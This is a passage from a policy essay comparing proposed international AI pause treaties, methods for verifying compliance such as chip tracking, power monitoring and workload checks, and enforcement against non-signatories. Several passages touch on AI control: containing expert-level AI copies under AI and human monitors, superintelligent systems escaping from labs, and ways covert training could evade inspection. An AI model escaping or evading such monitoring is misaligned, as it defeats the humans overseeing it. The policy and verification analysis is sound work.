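The drafters also accept some danger to keep current AI available. They would keep the chips and rely on monitoring, so a country that broke the treaty could start training almost immediately. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, which would give other countries time to intervene.

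They admit that a much shorter pause, of about five years, could also reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough. They want a treaty that can last for decades because world leaders could always shorten it, while a short treaty might expire before anyone had solved the problem.

### Plan A: supervised progress, then a pause

The main alternative is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. It is a scenario in which the US government makes good decisions while other countries pursue their own interests. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. When announcing the plan, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) said that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario if the two governments had not acted.

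Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains its terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move nearly all existing ones into licensed data centers that both can audit. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba continue to train and sell models there, but only up to a capability ceiling. From the early 2030s, both countries raise this ceiling together, at the same rate. Other countries follow the rules as observers with little say, and in return they get access to the models, data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth.

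Plan A also requires companies to make all their AI research public, including much more efficient training methods whose publication could violate MIRI's draft. This openness is meant to let governments understand what every developer is doing and help dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Plan A also predicts that companies will search less eagerly for new methods if rivals can copy them at once. But openness would also help anyone training a model in secret, and a published method can't be made private again if it turns out to be dangerous.

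The formal pause comes in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Millions or billions of copies then work on alignment inside guarded data centers, where other AI systems and human monitors watch them. Developers rely mainly on containing the copies, so they don't need to trust them fully. Alexander concedes that this would not work for a superintelligence.

In the scenario, the work succeeds by about 2040. People then give aligned AI systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. If the work fails, the pause can continue indefinitely, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Plan A would then become a pause until AI is safe, much like MIRI's, but with far more capable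 AI already in use.

Under Plan A, the economy would keep growing quickly during the pause. In the scenario Rodriguez and Cox describe, it grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and countries later agree to limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs, and everyone receives a dividend. Plan A is meant for people who fear extinction or dictatorship, and it would do very little for the nurses and students in the Freeze AI coalition who want to protect human work.

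### Why Plan A's authors don't want a full shutdown

The AI Futures Project calls a full shutdown Plan S. In the version it prefers, countries stop improving AI for at least three to five years and then resume much more slowly than under Plan A. The group considers this far better than a race, but worse than Plan A.

Their main worry is that no deal will last. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the plan, estimates a roughly 35–40% risk that an AI deal would collapse or become badly impaired within five years. If the risk stayed that high, a deal would have about a 6% chance of lasting 30 years in good condition. Outright collapse accounts for about half of Lifland's estimate. Counting only that risk, a deal would have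 about a 29% chance of lasting 30 years.

If a deal failed after three years, people under Plan A would have spent that time using increasingly capable AI systems for alignment research, while people under Plan S would have had only weaker systems to help them. Lifland also thinks, without much confidence, that better AI could help a deal last, for example by improving monitoring technology.

The other arguments against a long halt are that a hidden project could eventually catch up, that cheaper chips and better methods would make dangerous AI easier to build, and that AI might help prevent nuclear wars or pandemics. Alexander thinks these arguments allow a delay of one or a few decades, but not centuries.

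Supporters of a shutdown answer that Plan S is much easier to carry out. Its basic rule is that nobody trains a new AI until there is a very strong consensus in favour. Plan A requires officials to judge repeatedly whether dozens of companies have good enough evidence of safety to go further. Governments have shown some ability to enforce a simple ban, as with human cloning, but little ability to make such fine judgements about AI. Lifland concedes that Plan S's first phase is harder to get wrong.

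They also doubt that systems at top human level would help alignment research enough to justify building them, because they think the tasks current AI does well are not the ones holding the field back. And they worry that stopping so close to superintelligence would make the deal more fragile, since a country that left could reach superintelligence quickly.

Some would dismantle the chip industry during the halt so that a race could not resume immediately if the deal collapsed. Defenders of Plan A reply that a hidden stock of chips would become much more valuable if nobody else had any.

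Others object to the outcome Plan A would lead to, and better evidence about alignment or treaties would not settle that objection. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter calls a handover from people to AI in barely more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and says recent political momentum favours Plan S.

### PauseAI's agency and two shorter drafts

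PauseAI wants an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee a halt similar to the one MIRI proposes, but PauseAI would spread power more widely. All UN members would take part and a coalition of countries could block a superhuman system, while MIRI's plan begins with a council of two. PauseAI's version is fairer to countries that would share the danger but own little of the technology, though MIRI's could start with fewer signatures.

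Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a simpler treaty in 2023, based on a global compute cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives its threshold as 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of MIRI's limit and about a three-hundredth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Member countries would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Like the IDAIS scientists, Miotti and Wasil would put the burden of proof on developers.

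Scholefield and colleagues also detail the Existential Risk Observatory's own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which work continues until a safety institute objects. The institutes would examine each model above a compute threshold at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings, and governments would have to carry out any pause. The rule would ideally cover both military and civilian models. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to report how much compute their customers use.

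This treaty would be the easiest to accept, but it depends heavily on the institutes' tests. The paper quotes Britain's institute acknowledging that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. The most sensitive tests may also be limited to institutes in the developer's own country. An American institute might then have to decide whether to stop America's leading company, and China would have to trust its decision.

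| Draft | What it forbids | What stays legal | Who decides | Start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research on better general AI and AI chips | Existing models, smaller runs, research on specific applications | US and China, advised by a technical body | Six stages; no end date |
| Plan A, 2026 | Systems above a shared, rising ceiling; secret AI research | Commercial training and use in licensed data centers | US and China | Deal in 2029, pause in the mid-2030s, superintelligence in 2040 if it is safe |
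| PauseAI, 2024 | General models beyond GPT-4 without a guarantee of safety | Narrow systems and approved smaller models | International agency | Treaty among UN members; ends with safety and democratic control |
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Training above 10²¹ FLOP | Smaller runs | Member countries | Yearly review of the cap |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | Continuing with a model that poses an unacceptable risk | Other development, with audits above a threshold | AI safety institutes | A separate pause for each dangerous model |

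### A ban with exemptions or supervised development?

MIRI's draft would ban large training runs, with possible exceptions, and allow medium-sized ones under supervision. Plan A would allow supervised development up to a ceiling and forbid anything above it. The ceiling would rise at first but eventually stay fixed. The two plans differ mainly on how capable AI should be when everyone stops.

Stopping early leaves more room for error, but stopping later makes better use of a deal that might not last. As a rough example, suppose either deal has a 37.5% chance of failing within five years, the middle of Lifland's range. If the ban fails, the countries race again, with a 50% chance of catastrophe. If the supervised development deal fails, the chance is only 30%, because researchers have learned from stronger systems. The overall risk of catastrophe is then about 19% under the ban and about 11%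 under supervised development, assuming the supervisors never make a fatal mistake.

The two governments might make a fatal mistake, but supervised development would remain the safer choice as long as the total risk of one was below about 8.5%. If they raised the ceiling twice a year, they would make ten decisions in five years, and the risk from each could be no more than about 0.9%. If the stronger systems taught researchers less, so that a race after supervised development was 45% likely to end in catastrophe, the limit would fall to about 0.2% per decision.

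Supervised development therefore needs very good regulators and AI that really helps with alignment. Nobody has shown that either will be available. A ban needs less skill at the start, but it has to last longer, and it also needs skilled regulators once countries want to resume development. A treaty could begin as a ban and switch to supervision after regulators had gained some experience. MIRI's technical body could manage this change by raising its limits, provided the United States and China both agreed.

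### Should a joint international project be exempt?

Some drafts would stop companies from building the most powerful AI but let an international laboratory do it. Miotti and Wasil have proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would develop models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Scholefield and colleagues, a treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and forbid anyone, including the laboratory, to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

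A joint laboratory could make a treaty more attractive. Countries would have less reason to race if they shared the results, and those with no frontier company would gain something by signing. The laboratory might also draw technical experts into the institutions that oversee the treaty. Alignment researchers could study advanced systems there without commercial pressure to release them.

Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory from their treaty. MIRI's drafters reasonably urge caution because nobody, including an international body, knows how to align a superintelligence. A system that could escape from a company could also escape from a consortium. Experts from many countries would learn the most dangerous methods there and could take that knowledge home if the treaty collapsed. Whoever ran the laboratory would control the world's most powerful AI. Plan A reduces that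 last danger by keeping many companies in several countries at the same level.

MIRI could accept a joint project eventually, since a globally monitored one is among its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions. But it would wait until alignment research had succeeded, while supporters of an exemption want the laboratory to help that research succeed. Bilge's upper limit is a compromise that would let the laboratory work on fairly advanced models but not scale them up indefinitely. The limit is lower than the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024, but a laboratory full of the world's best researchers would probably learn to do much more with it.

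## Checking that everyone has stopped

Any of these treaties would fail if one country stopped and another only pretended to, and critics of a pause have good reasons to expect that. Anyone with a copy of a model can send it across a border in hours. The chips that answer customers' questions can also train a new model, and from the street a data centre doing either looks like a warehouse that uses a lot of electricity. Governments have also hidden bigger projects than a data centre, such as the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which had tens of thousands of employees. If AI development is as easy to hide, a pause would bind only the countries that keep their word.

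The reply is that copying a model doesn't improve it. Making a better one takes chips, electricity and skilled people, all of which leave traces. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that inspectors have to confirm both that declared computing is what its owner claims and that nobody is doing any undeclared computing. A country could pass the first check and still cheat at a secret site.

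### Counting chips

Aaron Scher of MIRI speculatively estimates that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips, and proposes tracking everything that leaves them. Inspectors at the gates could start counting new chips soon if the manufacturers agreed. They would also learn production volumes and customers, which chipmakers prefer to keep secret. Since China makes AI chips too, the United States would want inspectors at Chinese factories.

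The next step is to trace the chips to their owners. MIRI's survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), concludes that inspectors could start immediately if governments let them into data centers, where they would count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Chips could also confirm their own locations, a more advanced option that the Chip Security bill in the US Congress would require for exports. Each chip would answer a signal from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is less than 150 kilometers from the server. Either method would reveal to a rival where a country's computing power is, including any that its armed forces use.

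Tracking has worked badly so far. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. One percent of those chips, working together at the speed assumed earlier, could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 42 hours and 10²⁵ in about 18 days.

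Export controls are a harder test than a treaty in one respect, because the United States had to enforce them without China's help. Under a treaty, both governments would be looking for unregistered chips. But if the Chinese government wanted to hide some, it could start with those the United States has already lost track of. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that the United States could introduce in about a year. They would be more useful for tracking future sales than for finding chips that have already disappeared.

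### Finding the buildings

Large data centers are much easier to find. Scher notes that one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 uses as much as a fair-sized town. Satellite images can show the construction and cooling equipment, and electricity companies know how much power they deliver. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cites this visibility as a main argument for monitoring compute instead of data or algorithms.

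A 90-day run to 10²⁷ FLOP would use as much electricity as 130,000 homes. A run to MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would use as much as 130 homes, which is less than many office buildings use. Enforcing a low limit therefore depends on chip records and informants, because nobody could pick out such a site from above. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity, so all these sites are becoming harder to spot.

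Power use shows that a site is running, but not what it is running. But a site that draws almost no power can't be training anything, so a complete shutdown is the easiest kind of pause to check. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centers reopen.

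### Telling ordinary use from training

Determining what chips are doing is harder than finding them. Training and ordinary use consist mostly of the same kinds of multiplication on the same hardware. Reinforcement learning is even harder to distinguish from ordinary use because it includes a lot of ordinary text generation. An inspector who could read all the code and data could usually tell the difference. But the code and data include a company's most valuable secrets and its customers' private conversations, so researchers are looking for ways to check the work without seeing all of it.

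One way to check is to closely measure the electricity that AI chips use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing into an AI chip for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training or answering questions. A program learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among ordinary use, typically within three seconds.

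The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the readings. A more serious weakness is that the program has to learn from a sample of permitted work only. When the sample contained training, the program could miss later training without any sign that something was wrong.

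Inspectors could also limit how much data passes between groups of chips. In a large training run, the groups must keep exchanging updates to the model's parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters and each update takes one byte per parameter, a connection that carries 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours to send one update. Ten thousand updates would take 32 years. A written answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes, so the limit would hardly affect ordinary use. Scher thinks the idea is promising but asks whether it would still work if people got better at training over slow connections.

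Inspectors could also repeat some of the work. The owner keeps a record of every job, and inspectors pick some at random and run them again to see whether the results match. If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains how the owner could keep the records private. Inspectors would receive only a coded fingerprint of each record, which prevents the owner from changing the record later. The chosen records would then go into a secure computer that reports only the result, in an agreed format. This shows that the recorded jobs are genuine, but inspectors still need power meters or something similar to show that the chips did no other work.

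Cryptography may eventually make the repetition unnecessary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that proves a particular model produced a particular answer. The company suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with pacing rules, though they too cover only the answers that somebody asks about.

The most complete information would come from the chips themselves, which could log their computations or be designed not to exceed a FLOP limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues include such limits in their "pause button" but acknowledge that not all of its mechanisms are ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. The government being monitored would also hold the chips and could spend heavily on tampering with them. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single technique gives enough assurance that a chip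 has left the factory without hidden changes.

Compliance is easier to check if all training is banned. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking that chips only run permitted models and checking that training stays within agreed limits. *AI 2040* would begin with the first and add the second later. The second is probably harder, because inspectors have to judge the training instead of just detecting it. Pacing, the policy the companies prefer, may therefore be harder to check than a halt, though it may also be easier to win support for.

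### Asking the people

Baker and colleagues' scheme has six layers, each of which could in principle verify a whole agreement. One uses the chips' own security features, and two use devices attached from outside: network taps, which record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

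Governments could set up the whistleblower programmes and interviews now. These are also the main way to look for forbidden research, which needs much less equipment than a large training run. A witness can explain what a project is for, which can't be learned from measuring its power use. However, interviews might expose unrelated secrets, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors.

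It is unclear how often insiders would report a hidden project. If each member had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 100 staff would have a 63% chance of exposure that year. But employers choose people for secret projects for their loyalty and may threaten their families, which could make them less likely to report it.

### Inspectors now or instruments later

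Researchers seem to disagree widely about how soon a pause could be checked, but much of the disagreement is about how many secrets each side would give up. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that no new technology is necessary. Under its proposal, the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question employees, enter data centers, and read (but not change) the companies' messages, code and records of computer use. Many AI companies already log all of this for their own purposes.

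That would probably catch a large forbidden training run at an inspected company, but it would also show a rival government almost everything the company knows. AI Frontiers replies that determined governments can steal these secrets anyway. This is partly true, but stealing some of a company's methods is slower and less certain than receiving all of them. If the agreement collapsed, each side would resume racing with knowledge of the other's best ideas.

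Those who want to protect secrets expect to wait longer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that governments could verify compliance with AI rules in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to build special equipment and install it at each site. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that it will be possible to get around the devices in their scheme until research has made substantial progress.

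*AI 2040* is the most optimistic of the detailed plans. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of it, gives one to two years for developing the verification technology. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site. Cost is a weak objection to a pause. The development time is a stronger one, because Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

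Practical work is at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the hardware firm's pilot of network taps and repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. These are the right experiments, but a hostile government's site with 100,000 chips would be much harder to check than one rack. The American think tank IFP wants the US government to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures before anyone needs them.

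### How large could a hidden project be?

Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to detect the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. That would catch any attempt to match today's largest training runs, but a smaller project with 2,000 H100s could still exceed the limit in both PauseAI's proposal and the Sanders-Casar bill within 90 days. Scher is confident that big data centers can be found but unsure about small ones. He hopes that most small clusters belong to companies that will obey the law or employ someone who will report violations.

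Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that governments could declare. The summary of *AI 2040* sets a similar target of tracking 98.5% of chips. The remaining 1.5% would belong to many owners in many countries, so a single secret project could use only part of it. In the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total of around 200 million. That size is believable because Epoch AI's median estimate of the number already smuggled into China is higher.

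Such a project would progress slowly. *Plan A* (Larsen 2026), a list of questions for further research, estimates that an acceleration driven by automated research would take six times as long with a tenth of the compute (80% confidence interval 3.5 to 8 times). If a further tenfold cut had the same effect, a process that took one year at full scale would take 36 years with 1% of the compute, or 12 to 64 years using the ends of that interval.

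This is the best available answer to the fear of secret projects, but it is fragile. It extends a rough estimate well beyond a tenfold cut, and Larsen writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects. A hidden project could also start with a stolen frontier model, and every improvement in training methods would let it do more with the same chips. The summary of *AI 2040* assumes there are about ten years before someone could build a dangerous system with computing power that nobody can track.

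Training spread across many sites is harder to find than a hidden data center, because there may be no large building. About 20 groups of chips took part in training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above MIRI's threshold for requiring approval but less than half the amount it would ban. Dispersed training is still far behind the frontier, and joining thousands of groups would be much harder than joining 20. Dispersed training is therefore a problem for enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but for now only a small one for a limit of 10²⁶.

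### Missiles and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that inspection can work between enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union declared all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors from each side checked the lists. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left it. The factory still made a permitted missile that partly resembled a banned one, so the Americans could X-ray it to tell the difference.

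Inspectors could monitor chip factories in much the same way, by counting expensive chips at a few gates. Governments also have long experience of checking declared stocks. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains, countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons report how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors regularly check these reports.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted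 the programme existed in 1992.

This shows how little a promise is worth without inspection, and how long a closed state can keep its employees quiet. It doesn't show that inspection fails, since nobody had the right to inspect. If 30,000 people had worked in the programme for 15 years, Pasechnik would have been one defector in 450,000 person-years of work. Many of them knew only their own part of the programme, and fewer people worked there in the early years, but the share who defected each year was clearly far below 1%. Whistleblowers are likely to be much more useful in California than in an authoritarian country.

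Data centers are more like Biopreparat's laboratories than like missiles. A fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and British and American experts who visited some of the laboratories in 1991 saw suspicious equipment but got only denials. An AI inspector who found a large cluster running an unknown program might face the same difficulty. The X-rays at Votkinsk worked because both sides had agreed beforehand what to measure, and AI has no equally dependable measurement yet.

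Undetected cheating could also do more harm under an AI treaty than under a nuclear one. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of nuclear warheads, but a single hidden AI project might be fatal if it could build a superintelligence. On the other hand, Scher points out that an uncontrollable superintelligence would also kill the people who built it, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage. Leaders who believed this would have little reason to cheat, but a treaty also has to restrain leaders who don't believe it.

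### Which demands could inspectors check today?

A national law is easier to check than a treaty, because a government can search its own companies and demand their records. The table assumes an agreement between rival countries except where it mentions a national law.

| Demand | Can inspectors check it with present tools? |
|---|---|
| Stop building large data centers, or switch them off | Yes, with satellites, power records and visits |
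| Stop the AI Race: major labs pause frontier training | Largely, if the labs admit inspectors and accept the loss of secrets |
| Sanders and Casar: pause above 10²⁵ FLOP under US law | Largely, at known companies; less well for small clusters |
| PauseAI: no general models beyond GPT-4 anywhere | At large declared sites, but not worldwide |
| MIRI: no training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Not reliably, because small clusters are hard to find |
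| MIRI: no research on better training methods | No, apart from interviews, informants and intelligence |
| Amodei's pacing and Plan A's rising ceiling | Only with inspectors deep inside each company |
| Stop AI: no neural network above 10¹² FLOP | No, since any ordinary computer can exceed it |
| FLI: no superintelligence | Not until negotiators turn it into a rule that inspectors can measure |

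The last row shows a limit of all verification. Baker and colleagues stress that inspectors can confirm that a model used fewer than a given number of operations, but that someone else has to show that such a model is safe. If a treaty set the threshold too high, it would still allow a dangerous system, even with perfect verification.

A pause could therefore be checked at large sites, but mostly not at small clusters or in research. Two governments that wanted to stop frontier training next month could verify each other's compliance, but they would have to switch off most of their AI data centers or open their leading companies to each other's inspectors. The technology now in development would mainly let them check with less disruption and intrusion.

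## Countries that refuse to join or break the agreement

Inspectors can discover that a country is still training large models, but they can't make it stop. Opponents of a pause worry most about China. They say that if the United States halted AI development, Chinese companies would take the lead and build the dangerous systems anyway.

### How far behind is China?

MIRI's treaty drafters largely accept this objection. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) also concludes from game theory that a one-sided slowdown doesn't work. The usual reply is that a treaty would bind China too, which answers the objection as long as China signs and complies. Supporters of stopping before there is a treaty can instead argue that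 the American lead leaves room to slow down, and that Chinese companies would also slow down because they depend on American progress.

The US lead over China in AI hardware looks very large. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They estimate that it has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much, and Horinger will probably remain far behind it until at least 2028. Horinger's true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2.

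China is short of chips rather than electricity. Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) doubt that it will catch up by 2030 under American export controls. The gap in data center capacity is much smaller. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States. China is also building power plants quickly, and in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, Yew and Wen (2026) think this could help it narrow the gap.

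Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the hardware suggests. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) puts the American lead at three to six months, stretching to nine. Catching up evidently takes far fewer chips than leading. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, Horinger alone could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about 34 hours and a 10²⁶ FLOP run in two weeks. Epoch AI's comparison therefore suggests that China would struggle to win a race to train the largest models, but it doesn't suggest that China would be harmless if the United States stopped.

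If Chinese companies kept their present pace, the United States would lose a nine-month lead in nine months if it halted completely, or in 18 months if it halved its speed. If Chinese progress also slowed by a quarter, because there was less to copy, the United States could go at half speed for three years before losing its lead. The lead is long enough for a slowdown or a short pause, but not for a halt that lasts until somebody solves alignment.

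In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, and may be the most effective way to do so, because they copy American companies' methods and train on their models' output (distillation). He assumes that Chinese spies steal much of the rest. But Parekh reports that in November the American government and AI companies moved to block distillation, smuggled chips, and chips rented in nearby countries. If they succeed, the United States will have a longer lead to use up, but an American slowdown will slow China less, because Chinese companies will already be working without American help.

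### Do Chinese leaders want a deal?

China has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that the government's latest safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers describe.

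In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to a summary in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

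The essay shows that people close to the Party's leadership can now discuss human extinction openly. It is much weaker evidence that the leadership would accept limits, because it doesn't call for slowing down and may express only the journal's own view. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which sounds a lot like the start of the danger the essay describes. In July, Kokotajlo thought Chinese leaders probably didn't take loss of control very seriously and believed that time was on their side. The essay is some evidence against the first claim but not the second.

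The shortage of chips may persuade Chinese leaders that they can't catch up. They would then have a reason to want a deal even if they think AI is controllable, because it would stop the United States from pulling further ahead. But they would have little reason to sign one that made the gap permanent. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will never agree to permanent second place. They think that to get a mutual deal, the United States must be ready to threaten measures that would hold China back. Plan A instead proposes a trade in which the United States keeps its advantage in computing power but publishes its research. Kokotajlo calls the publication a serious concession to China.

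### Does the United States want one?

President Trump's position shifted several times in the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By early November he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The next day, after meeting Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

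Neither government has said much about what these guardrails are. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, and jacquesthibs notes that China's short record of the meeting adds little. A rule about military decisions limits how armies use AI, but it would not stop companies from training whatever they liked. The two countries reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024, and the AI race continued. The Shenzhen meeting shows that both leaders will discuss limits on AI with each other, which any treaty would require. But it is little evidence of whether they would sign one, and a president who drops an objection within two months might drop a commitment as quickly.

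On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This gives campaigners a deadline to hold governments to. But Guterres can't force governments to meet it, and a framework could require far less than a halt.

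Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%. Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Kokotajlo replies that self-interest is enough, because even a president who expects to control superintelligence should worry that a rival facing defeat would start a war to prevent it. In the roughly 100 war games his team has run, players representing the two countries have quite often agreed to shut down AI worldwide, but usually too late, for instance after a superintelligent system had escaped.

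### Acting at once or waiting for a treaty

The China objection applies fully only to a national ban that doesn't wait for other countries. The Sanders-Casar bill is the clearest example, because its ban and pause would begin as soon as it became law. If no foreign agreement followed, the pause might end fairly soon, but the ban on superintelligence would remain. The objection applies partly to PauseAI, which wants countries to act now but relies on a treaty for the long term.

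PauseAI Deutschland asks Germany only to start and negotiate an agreement, together with other EU members and partners such as Britain. It does not ask German companies to stop first. It points out that Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed a declaration on controlling frontier models in September, and that his digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has proposed an international AI regulator modelled on the nuclear one. Germany has little to lose by supporting an agreement, since it has no company at the frontier. But the EU has more bargaining power than its AI industry suggests, because ASML, which makes the machines used to manufacture chips, is Dutch.

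Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should first regulate AI at home, then seek a deal if China races ahead. He suggests, for example, requiring frontier companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% or 50%, which would erode the American lead much more slowly than a ban would.

### From incentives to air strikes

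Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join a treaty led by the United States and China, partly because members would get benefits that outsiders would not. Members could buy AI chips from one another, normally with approval, and run them under inspection. They would not sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. Outsiders would also need permission to buy any other chip made with 28-nanometer or newer technology, which includes the main processors in modern phones and computers. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet, although Scher and colleagues say members could end that too.

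This would put great pressure on most countries, because hardly any can make advanced chips themselves. It would work less well against China, which has Huawei, and even less well against the United States, where Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, but its disputed status complicates signing a treaty with China. Under the draft, Taiwan would declare itself bound by the treaty and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear material.

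If a country tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Sanctions have a mixed record. The UN lifted most of its sanctions on Iran after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the penalties. Sanctions also work slowly, and a government that expected to have superintelligence within a year might accept them.

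The draft allows members to take "protective actions" as a last resort, even against countries that never signed. These include cyberattacks on an AI project, seizure of its chips, and military strikes on its hardware. A member would need credible evidence, and its action would have to be necessary and proportionate. It would also have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not annex territory or overthrow a government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

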